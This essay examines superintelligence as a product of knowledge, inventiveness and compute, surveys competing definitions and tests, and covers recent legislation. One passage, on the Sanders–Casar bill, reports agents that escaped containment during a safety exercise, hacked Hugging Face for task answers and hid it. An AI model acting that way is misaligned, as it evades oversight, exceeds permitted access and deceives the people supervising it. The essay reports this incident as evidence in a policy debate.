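# Superintelligence as a product of knowledge, inventiveness and compute, and what that implies about the growth of intelligence

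## What does it mean to call superintelligence a product of knowledge, inventiveness and compute?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers on the subject disagree about whether anyone can build it and how quickly it would then improve. One way to estimate that speed is to treat intelligence as what a system knows, multiplied by how well it finds new ideas and by how much computing it can use. If these factors do multiply, a modest gain in each produces a large gain overall, but the same gains may amount to much less if the factors combine in some other way.

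In symbols:

S = K × I × C

In the formula, S is the intelligence of the system. K is knowledge, meaning the task-relevant information the system already holds, either in its trained weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) or in data it can look up. I is inventiveness, the ability to reach good new ideas or solutions from given knowledge and compute. C is compute, the computing operations available to train or run the system. There are no agreed units for K or I, so any numbers are illustrative. The exact formula has no single author and condenses several older ideas about what makes a mind powerful.

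Knowledge, inventiveness and compute are easier to tell apart in a system that has much more of some than of others. In *Knowledge reasoning and superintelligence*, Owen Cotton-Barratt separates knowledge from capacity for thought. He imagines a "naive genius" that might score 300 on an IQ test but has only the knowledge available in the year 600. If it had a large data centre, it would have plenty of inventiveness (I) and compute (C) but very little knowledge (K). It would be superb at thinking through long, complicated problems, but it would know nothing that people worked out in later centuries.

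Language models of early 2025 had roughly the reverse problem. They had absorbed much of what civilisation has written down and ran on enormous amounts of hardware, but they produced little new knowledge that was important by civilisation's standards. By the summer of 2026 this weakness was narrower. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) credits extra compute with large gains on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess, but reports that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of compute.

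A system can also have the facts and a sound method but lack the compute. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains all the facts the solver needs, and trying every route is certain to work. But for a couple of hundred cities, that search would outlast the universe even on machines millions of times more powerful than the best supercomputers. A cleverer algorithm needs less compute, which amounts to substituting I for C. The formula allows this trade, since S stays the same if C is halved and I is doubled.

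### Multiplying and adding

The obvious alternative to a product is a sum, K + I + C. If every factor starts at 1, the product is 1 and the sum is 3. Because these starting totals differ, the fair comparison is how many times larger each total becomes.

| Change from 1, 1, 1 | Product | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double one factor | 2 (2 times the start) | 4 (1.33 times) |
| Double all three | 8 (8 times) | 6 (2 times) |
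| Raise each by 10% | 1.331 (1.33 times) | 3.3 (1.1 times) |
| Raise one a thousandfold | 1,000 (1,000 times) | 1,002 (334 times) |
| Raise all three a thousandfold | 1 billion (1 billion times) | 3,000 (1,000 times) |
| Set one to zero | 0 | 2 (two thirds of the start) |

The 10% row matters most for arguments about growth. Multiplying out 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 gives 1 + 0.3 + 0.03 + 0.001. The 0.3 is the three growth rates added together, and the small remainder comes from their interaction, so when growth rates are small, a product grows at roughly the sum of its factors' rates. If each factor grows by 10% a year, the product grows by 33% a year and doubles in about two years and five months, while the sum of the factors takes more than seven years to double. After a decade, the product is 17 times its starting value and the sum is 2.6 times.

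The two rows with thousandfold growth are less intuitive. When only one factor grows, the product's growth multiple is never more than three times the sum's. The two rules diverge much more when all three factors grow together. The choice between a product and a sum therefore matters less to someone who expects only compute to soar than to someone who expects knowledge and inventiveness to soar with it.

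In a product, unlike a sum, the gain from one more unit of any factor also depends on the other factors. Better-informed and more inventive systems therefore get more out of the same hardware. One more unit of compute adds K × I, which is 1 for a system with K and I at 1, and 100 for a system with both at 10. In a sum, it would add 1 to either system.

Researchers already multiply in this way when they measure compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines better hardware, growing investment and more efficient algorithms into a single figure, effective compute, which it estimates is growing about tenfold a year. Multiplying is uncontroversial in this case because an algorithm that needs half the operations lets the same chips do twice as much work. Nobody has shown a comparably simple relationship for knowledge and inventiveness.

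### What a zero does

If superintelligence is literally a product of knowledge, inventiveness and compute, then it is zero whenever any one of them is zero. Whether intelligence works this way is disputed. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky once claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. If so, enough inventiveness and compute can make up for having almost no knowledge.

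*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a superintelligence with no knowledge is impossible, for two reasons. First, the available data may not contain the answer to a question. If a man says that he has three siblings, a brother, a sister and one more, even a superintelligence can't deduce the sex of the third from that. Second, even when the data do settle a question, getting to the answer takes steps, and a system can skip steps only by reusing something it has already learned. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker because the paper gives no estimate of how many steps it takes to discover gravity and says the number might be small.

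AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, shows that a factor near zero at the start can grow. It began with the rules and no human games, played against itself, and turned compute into knowledge until it played far better than any person. The rules gave it a perfect simulator, so it could generate as many correct observations as its compute allowed. Correct observations are much harder to get in physics and medicine. AlphaZero doesn't contradict the formula, which describes a system at one moment, but it does show that the formula leaves out how one factor can produce another.

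More alarmingly, the same arithmetic means that if two factors are already huge and the third is tiny, a small improvement in the third greatly increases the product. If K and C are 100 and I is 0.01, the product is 100. Raising I to 1 increases the product to 10,000, while the sum only rises from 200.01 to 201. In a passage from organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a case like this, in which a web-based system has computing power and everything else it needs for explosive growth "save for one crucial ingredient", and rapidly becomes superintelligent when that ingredient arrives.

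### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for rapid growth predates the formula and does not use it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make.

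The argument depends on feedback. If K, I and C each grow at a steady 10%, their product S grows at a steady 33%, which is fast but not explosive. For an explosion, S has to speed up the growth of K, I and C. Good did not say how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long each round would take. One possible answer to the first question follows from the product. A machine that makes its successor 10% better in every factor makes it 33% better overall.

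Good also distinguished compute from inventiveness. In a remark reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he said that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI systems have designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems, and leading companies increasingly talk of having each system do more of the work of building its successor, as in the loop Good described.

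### Faster, deeper and more numerous

A similar formula makes intelligence a function of operations per second, memory space and the power to compress and generalise. These correspond fairly well to compute, knowledge and inventiveness, although memory is only room for knowledge. The formula doesn't specify how the three combine. Statistics gives a reason to doubt the claim, sometimes made by people who hold this view, that more processors and more storage would be enough to reach superintelligence. A computer that estimates a probability by random sampling needs about four times as many samples to halve its error. Even then, it only approaches the best answer its original data support, because more computing doesn't add observations of the world.

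The AI researcher Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay he wrote with Ben Goertzel, makes a simpler distinction between faster and deeper thinking. A system thinks faster when the same mechanism runs at a higher clock speed, and deeper when the mechanism itself improves. Loosemore regards depth as harder to achieve and possibly subject to limits that nobody understands, whereas engineers have been speeding up hardware for decades. He writes 1H for human-level intelligence and counts a climb to 100H or 1,000H as an explosion. At 1,000H, if all of the gain were in speed, an AI scientist could go from school physics to relativity in a day, by doing the equivalent of a little under three years of human thinking.

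Critics object that speed is the wrong reason to be impressed by superintelligence. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* distinguishes a system that processes faster, remembers more and runs in many copies from one that does things people could not do even in unlimited time. On this view, people who make claims about superintelligence promise the second kind of system but describe the first. This is a reasonable objection to inferring a new kind of cognition from a bigger data centre. It is less relevant to the question of growth, because a thousand years of ordinary human science done in one year would transform the world even if people could have had every thought involved.

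Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, whereas Loosemore distinguishes two. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people manage tasks that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, adds a condition from Bostrom's definition that a quality superintelligence must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

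In the formula, speed and numbers are both ways of using compute, either to run one mind faster or to run more minds. Quality is closest to inventiveness. Knowledge has no form of its own, which is odd because a group often outperforms an individual by knowing more between its members. The guide compares the three forms to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Speed and numbers are easy to multiply, though the effects can differ. Someone who searches the internet ten times as fast finds a fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide says it is not obvious what it would mean to multiply quality by ten, but the formula requires such a multiplication to have a meaning because it assigns a number to I.

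### How far one factor can carry the whole

Loosemore's essay shows why the rule for combining the three factors matters. One objection to an intelligence explosion is that an AI might find its own software too complex to improve. Loosemore replies that it could leave the software alone and build faster hardware, since a thousandfold gain in clock speed would itself count as an explosion. This is correct if the factors multiply, because a thousandfold rise in C raises S a thousandfold. If they add, and start out equal, S still rises 334 times. But if the scarcest factor sets the limit, and that factor is knowledge or inventiveness, faster hardware doesn't raise S.

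Other writers expect far less from compute, even when nothing else limits its effect. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a gain of roughly 50 IQ points for every tenfold rise in effective training compute. A thousandfold rise would then add about 150 points, and going from IQ 100 to IQ 1,000 would take some 18 tenfold rises, which the author thinks may run into physical limits. The 50-point figure is a guess, and the author gives a range of 25 to 100. It is also unclear how many times more intelligent an extra 150 points would make anyone, so the estimate does not refute the idea that superintelligence is a product of knowledge, inventiveness and compute. It does make it seem much less plausible that a thousandfold gain in hardware would make a mind a thousand times more intelligent.

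The most obvious objection to Loosemore's reply is that faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. If experiments take up a tenth of a project's time, thinking a thousand times faster finishes the project only about ten times sooner. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) explores the point with simulated agents that search for improvements at different levels of intelligence. Even the most intelligent agent needed 902 units of time to find every improvement in a physical setting, against 9.4 in a digital one. Most of that gap arises because each physical test was set to take a hundred times longer, though the physical search problem also had a different shape. A more telling result is that moving from the superintelligent agent to a perfect one sped up the work by only 2% to 12%.

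Loosemore argued in 2011 that any speed limit set by slow experiments must lie some way off, because laboratories complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. This is decent evidence that research could speed up somewhat, but poor evidence that it could speed up a thousandfold. His better argument is that the length of an experiment partly depends on who designs it. An AI that needed to know how a silicon crystal grows might get the information from a few clever experiments on a tiny scale instead of waiting for one to grow. That speedup would depend on inventiveness, since faster hardware alone would not be enough.

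## How is superintelligence defined, and which definitions can be tested?

Testing whether S equals K × I × C requires a way to measure S independently of the formula. Some existing definitions of superintelligence set a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. Others rank systems, which shows that one is more intelligent than another but not by how much. A few give a quantity, which the formula needs because "doubling compute doubles intelligence" means nothing without a scale that shows when intelligence has doubled.

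Writers don't agree on what intelligence is. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring said that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. V. A. C. Henmon counted the knowledge someone already has as part of it, while W. F. Dearborn counted only the capacity to learn or profit from experience. Legg and Hutter noticed that the definitions often involve succeeding at goals and adapting to new circumstances, so they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Definitions of superintelligence mostly keep this breadth, but differ on what the system has to outperform and by how much.

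### Comparison with people

Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". This threshold is easy to apply at the extremes. A system that beat the leading specialists by a wide margin in every field tested would meet it, while one that lost to the average person in half of those fields would not. Between the extremes, the answer depends on which humans Bostrom means. A program could outperform the average person at medicine, law, chess and physics but still lose to specialists in each field.

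*From AGI to ASI* is much more specific. It defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all such tasks. Each group would have tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably do better than they would, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

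The definition limits people to tools from 2010 because people with good enough tools could always match a superintelligence by building their own and giving it the task. No system would then ever count as superhuman.

Nobody can run this comparison as an experiment, but history provides a rough substitute. Whole fields worked on some problems for decades before 2010 without solving them. If a system solved many of these problems within a year, in fields as different as mathematics, medicine and engineering, it would be hard to deny that it had met the standard. The substitute is biased, though, because it covers only problems that attracted a lot of attention and have solutions other people can check. It is little help in judging whether a system could run a hospital or negotiate a treaty.

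The DeepMind researchers also considered a stricter definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is superintelligent if it does as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They decided against it, partly because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might still contribute long after the system met the first definition. But it has a big advantage as a test, because it needs only people who are alive now, and each trial gives a number for how much they improved the result. Researchers could track that number in each field as it falls towards zero.

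### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into a formula, which gives every possible agent a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−L(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent itself is π, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen so far. An environment, μ, is a task together with its surroundings, which respond to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in a particular environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. L(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. (The usual symbol for this length is K, the letter that stands for knowledge in the product formula.)

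The term 2^(−L(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so the simplest environments count most. Suppose there are only two environments, with shortest programs of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. One agent earns 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one, so it scores 0.2. A second agent earns 0.4 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one, but scores about 0.13. The formula ranks the first agent higher, even though only the second can do the harder task.

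A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, initially favours the simpler ones, updates their probabilities as observations come in, and plans accordingly. *From AGI to ASI* places AIXI at the far end of a continuum, beyond people, AGI and superintelligence, but doesn't specify the score at which superintelligence begins.

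No program can calculate an agent's exact score, so no observation could settle it. Researchers could estimate the score by testing the agent on a sample of environments, but the result would depend on how they chose the sample and on the programming language they used to measure L. The DeepMind report also acknowledges that an average over all computable worlds may not reveal much about how a system would do in this one.

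Universal intelligence is a quantity, so in principle it could serve as S in the product, but it fits badly. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1, and an agent that scores 0.2 can never become more than five times as intelligent. Compute also has a different effect. In the product, doubling compute always doubles S. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more compute, but according to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for linear gains in intelligence.

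### Zenil's test of abstraction and prediction

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, uses the same theory to set a test that researchers can run. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he described superintelligence as a system that is flawless at picking out the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable, a standard people don't meet because they make mistakes.

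The test relies on compression. A sequence such as 010101010101 has a short description ("repeat 01"), while a random sequence usually has none shorter than itself. Anything that finds the short description has found the pattern and can continue the sequence by running the description for longer. Zenil thinks science works the same way, since astronomers began with long lists of the positions of stars and planets and found a few laws that generate them.

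Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, a paper from Zenil's group, gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each. Their score is:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model finds a genuine formula, ρ₂ is the share for which it only lists the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ is the share it copies out. Each δ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the degree of compression. A model that copies out every sequence can score at most 0.01, and one that always lists positions at most 0.1.

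GPT-4.5 did best of the chatbots, scoring 0.042. Its answers were all correct, but every one was a list of positions. Claude 3.5 found genuine formulas for 6% of the sequences, got 80% wrong and scored 0.033. The newer GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got every sequence wrong and scored 0.000. The researchers conclude that models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while getting better at tests designed around human abilities.

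The newer models' scores of zero are odd, though, because models from Mistral and DeepSeek scored 0.007 just by copying out every sequence, which the newer models could certainly have done too. The newer models probably tried to find real formulas and failed, which doesn't clearly show that they are less able. The models did much better when Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers attribute this to memorisation and leave those sequences out of the main ranking. That is reasonable for famous sequences, but it also removes most of the cases in which the models succeeded.

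A bigger problem is that the test can't show that a system is superhuman, because the results include no score for people and the researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well. Only AIXI and the group's own methods for estimating complexity get a perfect score. The researchers treat them as examples of superintelligence, though none of these can practise law or plan an experiment. They accept that a system could excel on the test without any common sense or social intelligence. So the test measures one ability that a superintelligence would presumably have, and sets a clear threshold for it, a score of 1.

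### Discoveries and profits

Loosemore and Goertzel use a different quantity, a rate of discovery 100 or 1,000 times the human rate, which is closer to what people care about when they argue about growth. In principle, it is simple to measure by dividing the number of discoveries made in a year by the number that people would have made without the system.

It is hard to decide what to count as a discovery. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts and an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. If each manuscript and each flaw counts as one discovery, and so does general relativity, AI is already far ahead of any physicist. If a discovery counts only when it changes a whole field, AI's rate is much lower. Different reasonable ways of weighting discoveries could change the answer tenfold.

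The rate of discovery also depends on how many copies are running. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might make 1,000 times as many discoveries as one good researcher, although no copy would be especially clever. The DeepMind researchers allow for this, since they count millions of instances working in parallel as a single superintelligence. The number of copies matters more for the product, where extra copies count as compute, so adding them can raise the rate without any change in I.

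Profit is much easier to measure. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to regard AGI as achieved once OpenAI developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. The companies needed a threshold because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had been achieved. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

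Accountants could more or less check the profit threshold, whereas no one could check Bostrom's. But profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as ability, so a superintelligence that its makers gave away would earn nothing, and a mediocre system with a billion loyal subscribers might pass. The figure was also meant only for AGI, not for superintelligence.

### Definitions in law and politics

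The Superintelligence Statement, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which makes the best specialist in each task the standard. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quoted this demand in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The demand includes conditions for lifting the ban, but doesn't specify what evidence would show that a system was superintelligent. A criminal law would have to be clearer about this than an open letter, because people could go to prison for getting it wrong.

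In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law banning superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early that month, applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced three weeks later used a narrower definition, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It required a system to exceed human performance, and to do so across most domains.

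These small changes in wording move the threshold a long way. The first version includes systems that only equal people, which almost everyone else calls AGI. The second is nearer to Bostrom's definition, although it drops "greatly" and replaces "virtually all" with "most". To apply either version, a court would need a list of domains. Someone who counted mathematics, coding and translation as three domains and all physical work as one would reach a different verdict from someone who listed every occupation separately.

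Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it compares with people on other tasks. The only conclusive evidence of this capability would be a system actually disempowering humanity, which would be too late to be useful, so regulators would have to rely on warning signs. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate and evade supervision, though rather weak evidence that they could overthrow a government.

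The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as anything that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen, points out that the sponsors' press release said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The release also said these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed characteristic. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw systems that people already use.

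Schlangen is right that this follows from the press release, but a court would look at the bill and the systems. "Automate" could also mean anything from running one experiment to replacing a laboratory. The bill is unlikely to reach a court soon, because it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It is still the most consequential attempt so far to write superintelligence into law, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

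The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the US standards agency last modified eight days after the speech, now uses the new name for the agency's ordinary work on AI research, testing and standards. Used this way, the term has no threshold and covers even a spam filter. Readers of US government documents from after September 2026 therefore have to work out which meaning the term has.

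### Four verdicts on the AI of late 2026

The choice of definition matters partly because these definitions lead to different conclusions about actual systems, including the strongest AI of late 2026.

| Definition | Evidence | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outperforms tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks | Superhuman in many respects, but weak at continual learning and robust planning | No |
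| Perfect score on Zenil's test | The newest models tested, from late 2025, scored 0.000 | No |
| 100 times the human rate of discovery | Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate | No |
| Matches people across a broad range of domains or tasks (the early September summary) | Expert-level work in mathematics, coding and many other subjects | Yes, on a natural reading |

The first verdict is clear only because the definition requires such breadth. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had discovered a proof in November 2026 while working with the company's Claude model. Solving a problem that old is the kind of result the DeepMind standard requires, although a proof produced by a person and an AI system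 together is not a clean test of the system alone. The case is much weaker outside mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* says that current models are not yet general enough even for AGI.

On that view, the same systems fall short of AGI but count as superintelligence under the early version of the bill, because DeepMind's definition covers most or virtually all tasks and the one in the summary covers only a broad range.

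The figure for the rate of discovery comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. This is a crude proxy because it measures the progress of one technology at one company and does not count discoveries. But a factor of 2 is so far from 100 that a better measure of AI research would probably lead to the same conclusion.

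The definitions differ in how they rank models as well as in where they set thresholds. Zenil's test ranks GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.2, while the standard tests of human abilities rank GPT-5.2 well above GPT-4.5. If S is Zenil's score, then S fell even though more knowledge, inventiveness and compute went into the newer models. Someone who trusted that score would have to reject the product formula or conclude that at least one of the factors had shrunk.

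### Has superintelligence already arrived?

The economist Noah Smith thinks the argument over thresholds has missed that superintelligence already exists. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion, March 2026), he points out that computers have had superhuman memory and speed for decades. People stopped calling these abilities intelligence once machines had them, and kept the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as using language and recognising patterns. Now AI does those things roughly as well as people do, and it still has the memory and speed. It can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no person can do.

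Smith admits that AI is worse than people at some tasks, but says that this is no reason not to call it superintelligent. People have worse working memory than chimpanzees and are worse than rabbits at telling sounds apart. Nobody concludes from this that people aren't intelligent, and neither weakness stopped them from taking over the planet.

Smith also relies on results. He says AI tools had helped get about 100 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked as solved since the previous October. The tools mostly helped by doing very good literature searches, but in at least two cases a model constructed an original proof with little human input. This was modest evidence for superintelligence in March. Much stronger evidence came in November, when AI helped mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis. The same month, an AI system produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis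 conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. *From AGI to ASI* lists this proof among recent results. Smith now looks more right than his critics about mathematics.

The best reply is that AI as Smith himself describes it doesn't meet the usual definition of superintelligence. He suspects that AI may never get much better than the most thoughtful people at judgement, taste and intuition. These skills are a large part of intellectual work, which includes deciding which problem is worth solving, whether an answer makes sense and when to give up. A system that only matches people at these skills doesn't greatly exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, even if it reads much faster.

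The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out what people and AI each lack. People can make up for poor working memory by writing things down. Smith says that AI would need permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and full automation of its own production before it could take control of the planet. A system needs the first two to complete a long project unsupervised. The human-obsolescence test can settle how much this matters. If adding a competent person to the team still improves the results on most kinds of intellectual work, AI has not surpassed people in the way that people surpassed chimpanzees.

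Smith could answer that he was only ever interested in whether AI can do enough to transform science and perhaps take over. That is a reasonable interest, but it concerns a different property from the ability to do every task. It is closer to the part of the Sanders–Casar bill about disempowering humanity. Much of the dispute disappears once each side says which property it means. Even people who expect superintelligence very soon tend to describe it as still to come. Common Dreams quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", meaning something that might be 1,000 times more capable than people in every field.

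### Defining superintelligence by its causes

Smith's argument has the same structure as the product formula and resembles Bostrom's case of a system that lacks one crucial ingredient. The definitions by performance can't express this, because they describe what a system achieves but not why. K × I × C proposes a cause, so it predicts which systems will improve with more hardware and which will improve more with better data. The bill's first precursor characteristic is similar, since it targets something that might produce superintelligence rather than superintelligent results.

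Some definitions of intelligence conflict with counting compute as one of its causes. In the collection by Legg and Hutter, Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, as well as possible to achieve goals. By that standard, compute is a resource that a system uses, not a factor of its intelligence, and a system that needs ten times the compute to get the same answer is less intelligent.

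A definition by factors also has no test of its own. The power of a car engine is, apart from a constant, the product of the average pressure in its cylinders, their volume and the engine's speed. Engineers trust that formula because they can also measure the engine's power directly on a test bench. Nobody can measure S directly. If S only means K × I × C, the formula is true by definition and can't be used to predict what a system can do. If S means performance, the formula is an empirical claim, but Bostrom's and DeepMind's thresholds only show whether a system passes them, which is far too little information to show that the three factors multiply.

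Ranking systems by their performance on a fair set of tasks would give evidence about whether knowledge (K), inventiveness (I) and compute (C) should be added or multiplied. Suppose one system has K, I and C at 1, 1 and 10, and another has all three at 3. A sum ranks the first system higher, by 12 to 9, while a product ranks the second higher, by 27 to 10. But this test requires agreed scales for the factors. If a defender of the sum may replace K, I and C with their logarithms, the sum will rank every pair of systems exactly as the product does.

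## Can knowledge, inventiveness and compute be told apart?

Knowledge (K), inventiveness (I) and compute (C) have to be told apart before people can agree on scales for them. If part of what people call knowledge is really inventiveness, multiplying the two counts that part twice. Compute seems the easiest to separate, since engineers can count operations. It is much harder to separate knowing things from thinking well, and psychologists have been trying to do so in people since the 1940s.

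### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into crystallised and fluid intelligence. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) describes crystallised intelligence as the ability to understand and use knowledge that comes from experience and education. Fluid intelligence is the ability to work through new problems that earlier learning can't solve. Psychologists typically measure crystallised intelligence with factual questions and fluid intelligence with puzzles about patterns of shapes. The two correspond roughly to knowledge and inventiveness. Neither corresponds to compute, presumably because human brains differ far less in processing power than computers do.

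Cattell's former student John Horn used a puzzle to show how the two abilities differ. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and are wearing a shoe, and half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x, write an equation and get 100. A child who hasn't could notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so there must be 100 shoes. Both get the same mark, so we can't tell from the mark whether knowledge or reasoning produced the answer, and the same is true of exam results for AI systems.

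There is good evidence that fluid and crystallised intelligence differ. People who do well on one fluid test tend to do well on others, and the link between fluid and crystallised tests is weaker. Fluid intelligence peaks at around age 27, while crystallised intelligence usually holds up until about 65. But they aren't completely separate, since people whose fluid ability declines fastest also tend to gain less crystallised ability, or even lose some. *Intelligence and Cognitive Development* adds that each of these factors is a statistical summary of who does well on which tests, and may not correspond to any single process in the mind.

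Cattell thought that people invest fluid intelligence in learning, so what they know today is the result of years of earlier thinking. In terms of the product, I produces K. The evidence is mixed. Most earlier long-term studies of this idea found that young people with higher fluid intelligence went on to gain more crystallised intelligence, but one found the opposite. Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German students in grades 7 to 9 twice, about a year apart, and found no significant effect. Cattell expected the effect to build up over many years, so this result doesn't count heavily against him.

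### Stored knowledge and capacity for thought

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who came up with the example of the naive genius from the year 600, applies the same distinction to AI. In his version, stored knowledge is the same as K, while capacity for thought combines the compute available for thinking with the algorithms that determine how it is used.

He then defines a system's crystallised intelligence as how well it performs with very little thinking, such as a single pass through a neural network, and its fluid intelligence as the improvement it gets from using its full capacity for thought. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly when it responds immediately and 70% after thinking at length, the 40% measures its crystallised intelligence and the extra 30 points measure its fluid intelligence. The two add up to the total only because he defined fluid intelligence by subtraction. The 30 points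 may still depend heavily on what the model knows, so the definition is not evidence that the factors should be added.

His clearest example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It improved in a loop:

1. The program starts with a database of games between human experts.
2. Two neural networks give it a general sense of good play. One suggests promising moves and the other estimates who is winning.
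3. To choose a move, a search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations. It uses the networks to decide which ones to look at and how good they are.
4. The program plays against itself and records which side wins.
5. These games, which eventually become better than any human's, join the database. Further training on them improves the networks, and better networks make the search more effective.

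The three factors are unusually easy to identify here. K is the database and the networks, I is the search algorithm, and C is the compute the program can use on each move. Engineers could replace the networks, rewrite the search or double the computing time per move, and see how each change affected the program's play.

It is harder to say which factor grew after a round of self-play. The program finds strong moves in unfamiliar positions that it would have missed before, so a psychologist who tested it on those positions would conclude that its fluid intelligence had risen. But the search algorithm and the compute per move have not changed. If inventiveness is the ability to find good solutions from given knowledge and compute, all of the improvement came from knowledge. I prefer this description only because it fits the formula. Saying that the program became more inventive is just as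 faithful to how people use the word.

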